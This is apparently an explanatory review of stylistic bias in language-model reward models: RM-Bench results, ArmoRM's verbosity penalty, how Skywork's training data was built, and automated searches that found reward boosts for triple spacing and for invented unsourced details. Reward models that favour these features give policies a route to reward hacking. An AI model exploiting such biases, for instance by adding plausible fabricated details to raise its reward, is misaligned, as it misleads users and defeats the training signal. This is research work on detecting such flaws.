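Let $c$ be the score advantage an answer gets from being correct, and $s$ the advantage it gets from the more elaborate style. The correct answer leads by $c+s$ in an Easy pair, by $c$ in a Normal pair and by $c-s$ in a Hard pair. If style has no effect, all three accuracies are the same. If correctness has no effect, Normal accuracy is 50%, and any gain in Easy accuracy from style is matched by an equal loss in Hard accuracy. Hard accuracy below 50%, which is worse than chance, means that $s$ exceeds $c$ in more than half of the Hard pairs.

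Of the top 20 reward models on RM-Bench in 2024, 13 scored below 50% on Hard, including the leader, a Skywork model. BTRM Qwen2 7B, for example, scored 90.7% on Easy, 69.7% on Normal and 34.5% on Hard. If score differences follow a normal distribution with the same spread in all three groups, the Easy and Hard figures imply that style shifts the score difference almost twice as much as content does. They also give an expected Normal accuracy of 68%, close to the measured 69.7%. The calculation is rough because the figures pool four subjects of very different difficulty.

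The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy measures the influence of style better than the Hard score alone, because a model that favors plainer answers can also score high on Hard. SOLAR 10.7B scored 69.4% on Hard but only 57.5% on Easy, which suggests that it prefers the plainer answer. The sign of the gap shows the direction of the preference.

The crossing of style and correctness is imperfect. A summary leaves things out, so in the Hard pairs a concise correct answer is compared with an incorrect one that may contain more true information overall. In the chat part, the detailed incorrect answers average 406 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the detailed correct ones 351, so even the Normal pairs slightly favour the wrong answer if a model rewards length. In mathematics the averages are nearly equal, at 504 and 500. For the harmful requests, an uncensored Llama model wrote the bad answers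 and GPT-4o wrote the refusals, which reintroduces a difference between authors.

Liu and colleagues also examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model that gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity. The correctness score clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety part. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so a score labeled "correctness" does not necessarily measure correctness.

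To test whether RM-Bench results relate to training outcomes, the researchers compared the benchmark results of four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, with the performance of policies trained with those models. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, policy performance had a correlation of 0.55 with RM-Bench results and 0.21 with results on the original RewardBench. With so few reward models, neither correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.51).

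### Searching without a list of suspects

RM-Bench can detect a preference for length or Markdown because its designers chose to vary them, but it would miss a preference for something they didn't think to vary, such as the number of spaces between words. Wang and colleagues built an automatic search for such unforeseen preferences. They count a feature as a bias if it raises the reward on average but an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it more often than not. The search runs separately on 20 topics, from Python debugging to conspiracy theories, using prompts that language models wrote.

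1. Six open language models, with one to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores their answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to one prompt in order of score and proposes features that tell them apart. The researchers reverse the scores it sees. It therefore looks for traits of bad answers while it is in fact describing the answers with the highest reward. Nothing in its instructions mentions reward models, which might prompt it to repeat biases already known from the literature.
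3. After removing near-duplicates, the program tests each candidate with counterfactual pairs and records the change in reward and the judge's verdicts.
4. It keeps the candidates that combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge.
5. A language model writes variations on the survivors, and old and new candidates go back to step 3.

After five rounds of testing, the researchers test the remaining candidates on new prompts, using all three rewriting models and a strict correction for the number of hypotheses. They then remove duplicates and features that people would not mind, and test the rest on another set of prompts. For Skywork-V2-8B, 17 candidates from seven topics reached this last test, and ten passed it with both the reward model and the judge.

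The strangest feature was triple spacing between words, which raised the reward on questions about the assistant's political opinions. The search that found it began with a typing error in one of the sampled answers. Spelling mistakes, the first hypothesis tested, lowered the score by 0.40, and repeated words, the second, lowered it by 0.76. Extra spacing, tried next, raised the score by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although the judge almost never preferred them. None of the originally sampled answers contained triple spaces, so no correlation in those answers could have revealed the effect. It appeared with most, but not all, conversational prompts that call for plain text.

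On questions about plausible but invented events, the reward also went up when an answer quoted a named official or agency without a source. The search found only this special case of the bias. The researchers suspected a broader pattern and wrote their own description, which called for specific false details that were "not overtly wrong". Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the fabricated version in only 16% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 2.52 points corresponds to a 93% chance of being the better answer.

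Other items on the list are more debatable. One is suggesting a mental health professional to users who believe in a conspiracy theory, if the topic causes them distress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored this as a flaw and the researchers agreed, but some readers would call it considerate. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead keeps a candidate only if the reward model's scores contradicted a clear human preference on the pair that suggested it, and if the score also responds to counterfactual edits in both directions. This ties each candidate to a human judgement, though only on the 50 pairs sampled for each reward model.

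Wang and colleagues also asked whether the repeated refinement is worth the trouble. The alternative is a flat search that proposes all its hypotheses at once and keeps the best, which they call best-of-N although it selects hypotheses rather than answers. Each version of the search tested 320 candidates: in five rounds with four variations per survivor, in three rounds with eight, or in a single round. To compare the results, they sorted the biases found from strongest to weakest and computed

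$$\sum_i R(A_i)\Big(1-\max_{j<i}\langle e_i,e_j\rangle\Big)$$

where $e_i$ is an embedding of the description of bias $A_i$. A bias that merely rewords a stronger one adds almost nothing to the sum. Five rounds gave the best results and the single round the worst, with roughly the same order across the six topics that yielded any biases. Each version ran only once, however, and the researchers say that firm conclusions would take more runs.

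To estimate what the search misses, they planted biases. They added a bonus for a feature to one copy of a reward model's scores, subtracted it from a second copy that stood in for the judge, and added random noise to both. The proposing model often named an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly" even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. This suggests that it lists conspicuous features whether or not they correlate with the score, and that the later steps have to filter out those that don't. It did worst with features that nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had. Each success rate comes from only ten trials.

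An empty result therefore doesn't show that a reward model is unbiased. In 13 of the 20 topics, the search found nothing that survived, and it covered only Skywork's second series of reward models. Finding that triple spaces raise the reward also doesn't show that a policy will learn to use them, and the same limit applies to any test on fixed answers.

### Scoring every one-word answer

When answers are very short, one can score every possible answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and scored every token in the vocabularies of ten reward models as an answer. The models included ArmoRM and three Skywork models. Those built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Gemma 2 have about 256,000, including fragments of code, emoji and variations of blank space.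 The study found "Love" at the top of one ranking and "Freedom" at the top of another.

A short list of hand-picked answers would have missed the patterns at the bottom of the rankings. One reward model ranked slurs and words for violence lowest. In a second model from the same developer, the lowest-ranked answers were mostly scraps of programming code such as ".assertFalse". Both models ranked terms for minority groups near the bottom.

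A simple check for artifacts is to score the same words as answers to two questions, one asking for the best thing and one for the worst. If a reward model scored only how well a word fits the question, few words should score highly on both. Some words still did, including "sonder" (a recent coinage for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own), the non-committal "depends" and the refusal "impossible". Part of these words' scores seems to be independent of the question.

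A complete set of scores can still be confounded. Common words scored higher than rare ones in all ten models when the prompt asked for the best thing, in eight when it asked for the greatest and in seven when it asked for the worst. Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers controlled for the words' emotional value. The effect remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". The result for "best" suggests that much of the apparent effect of word frequency came from the words being positive. The researchers suspect that word probabilities learned in pretraining influence the reward.

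Exhaustive scoring also quickly becomes impractical for longer answers, since the Gemma vocabulary allows about 65 billion answers of just two tokens. For longer sequences, Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method, which found similar patterns but does not cover every answer. A single token has no layout, length or argument, so the ranking cannot show how a reward model weighs these against content.

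### Benchmarks with cues of their own

A reward model can also do well on a benchmark by scoring style, if style happens to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a program that looks for such cues in a dataset. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The program runs this code on all the examples and keeps the patterns that predict the label both in one part of the data and in a part it had set aside.

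On the Safety subset of RewardBench 2, the strongest cue was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. An odds ratio divides the odds of a label when the cue is present by the odds when it is absent. If a response without an apology had a 50% chance of carrying the label, one with an apology would have about a 99% chance. The cue's reported precision, the share of matching cases that carry the label, was 1.00. A reward model could therefore get much of its safety score by rewarding apologies, without assessing whether the request was dangerous.

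Refusing a dangerous request is also correct, so refusal is not a purely stylistic cue. Movva and colleagues' reward model had learned to penalise refusals, so it did badly on the same subset. To distinguish a reward model that favours refusals only when they are warranted from one that favours them regardless, a benchmark needs requests that should not be refused, like the 157 harmless ones in RM-Bench.

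Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench 2 for cues but did not test whether any reward model uses them. Their experiments on other tasks show that a cue in the training data does not necessarily affect a model's predictions. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and found ten cues in the training data. They then edited out each cue while preserving the relation between the sentences. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the cues and RoBERTa's on six. One cue with an odds ratio of 10 affected neither model. The edits often removed several cues together, so the measured shift in predictions is an upper limit on any single cue's effect.

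Elsewhere in RewardBench 2, the direction of the cues varies. In the Focus subset, which tests whether an answer stays on topic, the rejected answers tend to be longer and more heavily formatted. A reward model that favors long answers therefore loses points there, while one that favors short answers gains points from its bias. Headings are a cue in the factuality questions, an instructional opening is a cue in mathematics, and length is a cue in the ties, with an odds ratio of 2.0. For precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate cues reached significance. That subset may have no such cues, or it may have some, such as a confident tone, that a true-or-false rule in code cannot capture.

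## What do the ArmoRM and Skywork reward models show?

ArmoRM is an open reward model from 2024. Its developers noticed that it favoured verbose answers and built in a correction. Other researchers used ArmoRM's scores to label preference pairs, and the company Skywork AI took most of the training data for its first reward models from those pairs. In 2025, Skywork AI used that dataset as the starting point for one more than 300 times as large. Both teams published their methods in detail, so readers can trace a bias, and the attempts to correct it, from one model to the next.

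### ArmoRM's 19 ratings

An ordinary reward model returns a score without a reason. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), Wang, Xiong and colleagues wanted a score that people could separate into its components. If people could see, for example, that 60% of an answer's score came from its length and 40% from its helpfulness, they could remove length's contribution.

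ArmoRM was trained on ratings instead of choices because choices discard information. A pair of answers rated 1 and 5, for example, yields the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3. The ratings came from eight datasets and covered 19 "objectives", including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability. About 200 people in the United States rated one of these datasets, HelpSteer, and their ratings included verbosity. GPT-4 rated the largest, UltraFeedback, which contributed 240,000 examples, compared with 35,000 from HelpSteer.

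ArmoRM passes the prompt and answer through a Llama-3 model with eight billion parameters, and a linear layer turns the resulting list of numbers into 19 predicted ratings. The developers trained only this layer and froze the Llama-3 model, which they took from an earlier Bradley-Terry reward model. ArmoRM can therefore only recombine features that the earlier model already computed. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the earlier model's developers assembled about 700,000 preference pairs, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labeled more than half of them.

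A second small network, the gate, reads the prompt and assigns each objective a nonnegative weight, with the weights summing to one. The gate can give safety a large weight for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and a small one for an algebra question. The final score is the weighted sum of the ratings.

### The verbosity penalty

Wang and colleagues found that most of the 19 objectives were highly correlated with verbosity. The gate could not correct this, because an average with non-negative weights can't subtract anything. They therefore adjusted each rating $r_i$ before the gate combined them:

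$$r_i' = r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Here $r_{\text{verbose}}$ is ArmoRM's prediction of the verbosity rating, not a word count. The developers chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted rating had a Spearman correlation of zero with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the values.

The calculation is simpler with ordinary linear correlation. Suppose helpfulness and verbosity each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.7. The covariance between adjusted helpfulness and verbosity is then $0.7-\lambda$, which is zero when $\lambda=0.7$. Suppose also that a long answer is 1.4 standard deviations above average in helpfulness and 2 above in verbosity, while a short answer is 0.3 above average in helpfulness and 1 below in verbosity. Before the adjustment, the long answer leads by 1.1. Afterwards, the long answer scores $1.4-0.7\times 2=0$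 and the short one scores $0.3+0.7=1$, so the short answer ranks higher.

A value of $\lambda$ that suits one dataset may not suit another. If the original correlation were 0.2 on another set of prompts, subtracting 0.7 times verbosity would change it to about −0.45, and shorter answers would tend to get higher ratings. If it were 0.9, the correlation would fall only to about 0.42, and longer answers would still tend to get higher ratings. UltraFeedback could contain both kinds of prompt, with the two errors cancelling in the correlation for the whole dataset.

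Even on UltraFeedback, the condition applies to each rating across the whole dataset, but a reward model is used to compare answers to the same prompt. And even if every rating has a Spearman correlation of zero, their weighted sum may still have a nonzero one, particularly when the weights change with the prompt.

A reward model can also penalize length and still show a correlation of zero if the longer answers in UltraFeedback are better on average, as in the earlier example of confounding.

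ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its frozen layers. The developers did not report results without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from it. Later measurements in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggest that style still affected ArmoRM's accuracy. On RM-Bench, it scored 80.4% when the correct answer was the more elaborate one (Easy) and 55.8% when it was the plainer one (Hard).

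### ArmoRM as an annotator

Wang and colleagues suggested that ArmoRM could replace GPT-4 in many annotation jobs at lower cost. Magpie, a family of datasets written entirely by language models, used ArmoRM for annotation. To create the data, a chat model is given only the text that normally precedes a user's message. The model generates a question and then answers it. ArmoRM scored five answers to each question, and the highest-scoring answer was labeled chosen and the lowest-scoring rejected.

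All five answers came from the same model, so the pairs lack the differences between authors from which reward models learned to recognise a house style. However, pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest widens the gap in any feature that affects ArmoRM's scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of five answers differ by 2.33 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.13 for two random answers. If longer answers tend to score higher, the expected difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers also roughly doubles.

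Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, built a dataset of 81,973 preference pairs from Magpie and three other sources. Liu and colleagues list the sources as follows.

| Source | Pairs | Who wrote the answers | Listed annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 29,682 | Llama 3.1 70B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Ultra | 27,785 | Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | 2,030 | Llama 3 70B | ArmoRM |
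| Magpie Air | 42 | Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | People |

ArmoRM labelled 59,539 of these pairs, or 73%. The table lists another 13,930, or 17%, as labelled by people, but this overstates how often a person judged which answer was better, because it includes pairs from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. There, a fixed rule decided the preference. A refusal won if the request was harmful, and a helpful answer won if it was not. The team also kept only the WildGuardMix pairs that an earlier version of its reward model ranked correctly, because training on all of them had harmed general performance. In the remaining pairs listed as human-labelled, which came from HelpSteer2 and made up 9% of the total,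 people had rated the helpfulness of both answers.

### A correction by hand

Magpie made up about 93% of a pool of 378,000 pairs, so the team kept only some of the Magpie pairs. They averaged each pair's two ArmoRM scores and took the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else. As a result, half of the selected Magpie pairs are about mathematics.

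While preparing this selection, Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers by Llama 3 8B higher than answers by the 70B models. They expected the larger models to write better answers, so they suspected a rating bias in ArmoRM. To restore the expected order, they subtracted 0.1 from every score in the 8B subset and 0.05 from every score in the Llama 3 70B subset. They did not optimize these values.

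Suppose a pair from the 8B model has scores of 0.20 and 0.14, and a pair from Llama 3.1 70B has scores of 0.15 and 0.11. The 8B pair ranks higher because its average is 0.17, compared with 0.13. Subtracting 0.10 from both of its scores lowers its average to 0.07, so it now ranks lower and may drop out of the dataset. The correction can't reverse the label, because both scores fall by the same amount and the chosen answer still leads by 0.06. In the final selection, 42 of some 98,000 pairs from the 8B model remained.

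If ArmoRM overrated the small model's answers because of a stylistic habit, the same habit could also have decided which of five answers to a question ranked highest. Subtracting a constant would leave that error in the labels. Alternatively, the 8B model may have scored high because it asked easier questions, since each model in Magpie invents its own. Scoring all the models' answers to a shared set of questions would distinguish the two explanations, but the team did not report such a test.

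### OffsetBias and version 0.2

About a tenth of the dataset consists of OffsetBias pairs, which were meant to counteract stylistic bias. In these pairs, the rejected answer is well written but contains a specific error. A reward model that relies on polish or length will get many of them wrong during training, and can lower its loss by learning to detect the error. Liu and colleagues did not train a model without these pairs, so their effect within this mixture is unknown.

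The first Skywork models did very well on RewardBench, and the larger one, built on Google's Gemma 2 27B, ranked first with a score of 93.8. The benchmark's maintainers then warned Skywork that about 5,000 prompts in Magpie Ultra overlapped with the test questions. They suspected that Llama 3.1 405B had been trained on these questions and reproduced them when prompted to write new ones. Skywork removed the affected pairs and released the remaining 77,000 as version 0.2. ArmoRM had labeled all the removed pairs, so the share of pairs it had labeled fell slightly, to 71%.

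RewardBench scores rose after the removal, to 94.3 for the Gemma model and from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model built on Llama 3.1 8B. If the overlap had inflated the scores, one would expect them to fall. The team guessed that many of the removed pairs had conflicted with the benchmark's preferences, but did not settle the question.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports, however, that the smaller model's average across RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard scores fell from 71.8 to 64.7, while the Gemma model's fell by less than a point. The missing pairs may not be the only cause, because the team also changed how it decided when to stop training. For version 0.2 it used a small validation set from Magpie, so it chose the stopping point by how closely the model's preferences matched ArmoRM's.

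### What the first Skywork models learned

Both version 0.2 models scored below 50% on RM-Bench Hard. These results are from the V2 paper, except for the last column, which shows the difference between Easy and Hard.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (Llama 3 8B) | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 24.6 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 | 21.2 |
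| Skywork v0.2 (Gemma 2 27B) | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 0.6B) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |

The Gemma model has the usual preference for elaborate answers, and it is much stronger than ArmoRM's. The Llama model did worse on both Easy and Hard than on Normal, which is odd because a uniform preference for one style would lower only one of the two scores. Both can fall if the model favours elaborate answers to some prompts and plain answers to others, so the small gap between Easy and Hard in the table may understate how much style affects this model.

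An independent experiment is evidence that the data is a source of the Gemma model's bias. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on the version 0.2 pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Over five runs it averaged 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, almost the same as Skywork's own model, which is three times as large. In mathematics it scored 88.7% on Easy and 21.4% on Hard, which means it chose a more elaborate wrong solution over a plain correct one almost four times out of five.

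The two Gemma results are similar, but the Llama model trained on the same pairs behaves differently, so the base model also matters. How much of the bias came from ArmoRM's labels is less clear. The Gemma model is more sensitive to style than ArmoRM itself, which could result from pairing the best and worst of five answers, from the other data, or from Gemma. Separating these causes would require relabeling the same Magpie answers with a different annotator and training the same base model again, which none of these teams did.

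The question matters beyond Skywork's own models. When Liu and colleagues examined RewardBench in 2025, 16 of its top 20 models were derived from the first Skywork models or trained on very similar data.

### Skywork-V2 and its 26 million pairs

For its second series of reward models, Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. It selected the pairs in two stages. The first stage involved people and produced about a million pairs over eight rounds.

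It began with the 77,000 pairs of version 0.2, including ArmoRM's labels. For each pair, a language model described the task, listed what a user would want from an answer and wrote a guideline for judging it. Human annotators then checked the label. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final judgment. Human-verified pairs went into a "gold" set for testing, and pairs labelled by language models went into a "silver" set for training.

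In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. It then searched the unchecked data for pairs that resembled the reward model's mistakes. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice, the number of similar pairs to fetch was

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

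A wrong prediction thus added eight new pairs, a correct one with $p=0.6$ four, and a correct one with $p=0.95$ one. Several language models labelled the new pairs by vote. Their instructions included similar pairs that people had already judged, and the order of the two answers was random.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without any human judgments. One filter kept a pair's existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it, and otherwise used the language models to decide. Another used a separate reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. It kept a label only if this model and either the language models or the first reward model agreed with it. About 25 of the 26 million pairs came from this second stage, so human judgment influenced most of the data only indirectly.

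Even so, the human part seems to have been essential. Liu and colleagues tested the components in the first round, using the average score over several benchmarks. Filtering by language models alone improved the average by 0.1 points, while human curation improved it by 2.3. In a second experiment, the gain was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 when they also had the generated guidelines, and 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. Adding 12 million pairs without curation did not improve on the starting model. These averages do not isolate style, so they can't show which part of the procedure reduced stylistic bias.

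Filtering by agreement between models can amplify a bias the models share. In the earlier example of 100 doubtful pairs, annotators chose the longer answer 65 times. If the filtering models share a slight preference for length, they will keep those 65 pairs and reject the other 35, and length will predict every remaining label. In an experimental version, the researchers also reversed the labels of rejected pairs and added them back, which in this example would make all 100 labels favour the longer answer. They acknowledge that their filters may be biased and that they did not verify the reversed pairs.

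The RM-Bench results suggest that this did not happen on a large scale with the styles the benchmark varies. Hard accuracy was 86.5% for the V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B, against 49.3% for its version 0.2 predecessor and 42.1% for the version 0.2 Gemma model. The comparison with the predecessor is more informative because both models start from the same version of Llama and use the same loss. The experimental version with reversed labels reached 93.5%.

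A reward model's Hard accuracy can rise because style affects its scores less or because correctness affects them more. The rough calculation applied earlier to BTRM Qwen2 7B can estimate both effects. In the version 0.2 Gemma model, correctness adds about 0.5 to an answer's lead, in units of the spread of score differences, and a more elaborate style adds 0.7. In the V2 Llama model, the figures are about 1.5 and 0.4. Style therefore has a larger effect than correctness in the Gemma model, but only about a quarter of the effect of correctness in the Llama model.

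The same calculation gives ArmoRM 0.5 for correctness and a little under 0.4 for style. By this rough measure, the V2 model is about as responsive to style as ArmoRM, and it scores much higher on Hard because it is far better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. When two answers are equally correct, style may still determine which one scores higher.

Scores also vary among the V2 models. The Qwen3 8B model was trained on the same 26 million pairs as the Llama model but reached only 70.1% on Hard, and the smallest Qwen3 model reached 54.8%, slightly less than ArmoRM. RM-Bench does not cover every artifact. Researchers have found that V2 models respond to length and to agreement with the user, in addition to the preferences for triple spacing and invented details described earlier.

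### Verbosity inside the two models

Scores show that a reward model responds to verbosity, but not how it computes that response. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models from the inside, compared ArmoRM with the version 0.2 Llama model from Skywork. Both have 32 layers. Each layer adds its output to a running list of 4,096 numbers, and the Skywork model computes the reward from the final list $h$ as

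$$r=w_r^{\top}h+b$$

where $w_r$ is a fixed list of weights and $b$ a constant. Applying the same weights after an earlier layer shows what the reward would be if the computation stopped there. For a preference pair, one can then find the depth at which the gap between the two answers first reaches half its final size.

On 95 RewardBench pairs chosen to test verbosity, this happened on average 93% of the way through the Skywork model and 68% of the way through ArmoRM. The standard deviation was 6 percentage points for Skywork and 24 for ArmoRM. Skywork's figures for helpfulness, safety and correctness were also 90 or 91%, so the lateness isn't specific to verbosity. ArmoRM's figures ranged from 64 to 78%.

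Nadaf also looked for a direction in $h$ that corresponds to verbosity, by contrasting the models' internal states on verbose and concise answers. The cosine between this direction and $w_r$, which runs from −1 to 1, is positive if moving towards verbosity raises the reward and zero if it has no effect. It was 0.323 for Skywork and −0.052 for ArmoRM, so Skywork seems to reward verbosity while ArmoRM seems nearly neutral.

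Several details weaken that conclusion. In the Skywork model, all six concepts tested had cosines between 0.245 and 0.340, including both confidence and hedging. These two are near opposites, so the directions may share a component unrelated to the named concepts. Adding each direction to the model's internal state changed the reward in proportion, but the size of the change was close to 2.9 times the cosine for all six, so this second test adds little to the first.

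ArmoRM has no single $w_r$, so Nadaf used the average of the weights for its 19 objectives. That average leaves out the gate. If Nadaf took the weights directly from the linear layer that predicts the objectives, the average also leaves out the verbosity penalty, which ArmoRM applies after that layer. The value of −0.052 is therefore poor evidence that the penalty worked.

Nadaf tested the effect of length directly by scoring longer and shorter versions of answers. The Skywork model scored the shorter versions higher, and ArmoRM showed almost no preference. The test used just three pairs per model, and Nadaf treats the result as only a rough indication.

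The depth figures also don't show which layers cause the preference. Nadaf swapped the outputs of individual components between the better and worse answers in a pair and measured how much the reward changed. In the helpfulness pair, the last layers of the Skywork model contributed most to the reward by the formula above, but swapping their outputs had almost no effect, while swapping the outputs of the first two layers had the largest effect. Nadaf tested only one pair each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, and none for verbosity.

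## Do reward models still prefer longer answers?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI researchers trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Length was already a known confounder, so they used only posts whose original summary had 24 to 48 tokens, to reduce its influence on people's judgements. The policies still learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the policies' summaries to the originals by about five points, to about 65% for the largest policy.

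The team also tested the reward model directly, using summaries that labellers had improved with small edits. A separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model preferred it 82.8% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the rate fell much further for the reward model, to 62.6%, than for people, to 76.4%.

A year later, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) tackled the problem in its instructions to labellers. They had to imagine that a 100-token summary had a budget of 100 tokens and a 200-token summary a budget of 200, and choose the one that used its budget better. Length had no significant effect on their judgements.

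By 2023 researchers treated length bias as a general problem of RLHF. According to *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reported that a reward based on length alone could reproduce most of the improvement that policies gained from existing reward models. Many papers still define the bias only as a preference for longer responses. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee), for example, calls it a systematic tendency to favour them. However, several recent reward models favour shorter responses when correctness is held fixed.

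### Five reward models on school mathematics

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models in their GSM8K comparison, which pairs a concise correct solution and a verbose correct solution each with an incorrect one. The oldest model, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, is built on DeBERTa, a smaller and older type of language model. Three belong to the Skywork-V2 series, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained the fifth alongside RewardBench 2.

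To make the answers, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model rewrote the correct solution at two to three times the length, adding explanation and context but keeping the result. The concise correct solutions average 171 words, about the same as the incorrect ones, and the verbose rewrites average 477.

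| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 0.6B) | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Ai2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa prefers longer answers. It did no better than chance when the two solutions were about equally long, so its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution was the verbose one is little evidence that it can judge mathematics. It would probably have preferred a verbose wrong solution to a concise correct one about as often. DeBERTa also scores only 26.4% on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%.

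The four newer models can distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, but less reliably when the correct solution is long. Because the incorrect solution was the same in both comparisons, the Ai2 model must have scored the concise correct solution above it and the verbose correct solution below it on at least a quarter of the problems. The rough calculation applied earlier to RM-Bench suggests that, for the Ai2 model, correctness adds about 0.9 to a solution's lead and verbosity subtracts about 0.7, in units of the spread of score differences. For the Skywork model built on Llama, the figures are about 0.7 and 0.2.

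Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that the developers had curated to remove a preference for verbosity, but they did not test this by training a model with and without the curation. The table suggests that both the base model and the data matter. The three Skywork models share their training data, yet their penalties range from 7.5 to 13.9 points. The Ai2 model and one Skywork model are both built on Llama 3.1 8B, yet their penalties differ by a factor of three. The penalty does not show that people prefer shorter answers, because language models and reward models labelled or filtered most of the Skywork-V2 pairs without a human judgement.

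Some of the penalty may be deserved. Few readers want 477 words on a grade-school problem, so a reward model could reasonably score the concise solution above the verbose one, but that would not justify scoring a wrong solution above both. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes. The researchers verified the solutions before Llama expanded them, and an eight-billion-parameter model may well add a false step when it adds 300 words of explanation.

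The RM-Bench results seem to contradict the GSM8K experiment, but the two tests vary length differently. On RM-Bench, the Skywork-V2 model built on Llama did better when the correct answer was the more elaborate one, which suggests that it prefers elaboration. The short answers in RM-Bench are summaries of a normal answer, while the long answers in the GSM8K experiment stretch a complete solution to almost three times its length. A reward model may raise the score until an answer is complete and lower it once the answer runs too long. Testing this would require several versions of each answer, each longer than the last.

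### A positive correlation alongside a penalty

Fein and colleagues also computed the correlation between score and length across the answers in RewardBench 2. It was positive for all five models, even the four that penalised verbosity. For the Skywork-V2 model built on Llama, it was 0.267, less than half of DeBERTa's 0.611.

Part of the explanation is that this correlation pools answers to different prompts, whose scores are not comparable. If a reward model gives 2 points to a five-word answer naming a capital city and 8 points to a 500-word answer explaining a tax rule, length and score rise together, but the six-point gap could come entirely from the difference between the prompts.

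Computing the correlation separately for each prompt avoids this. To test best-of-N selection, the researchers had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chat assistants, and to each of 807 GSM8K problems. The table compares the average linear correlation within a prompt with the pooled Spearman correlation on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, pooled | AlpacaEval, within a prompt | GSM8K, within a problem |
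|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 0.6B) | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Ai2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

Some of the drop could come from the different prompts and answers. But on the AlpacaEval answers alone, pooling across prompts gives an average correlation of 0.316 in absolute value, compared with 0.10 within prompts, so most of the apparent link between length and score on those answers came from differences between prompts.

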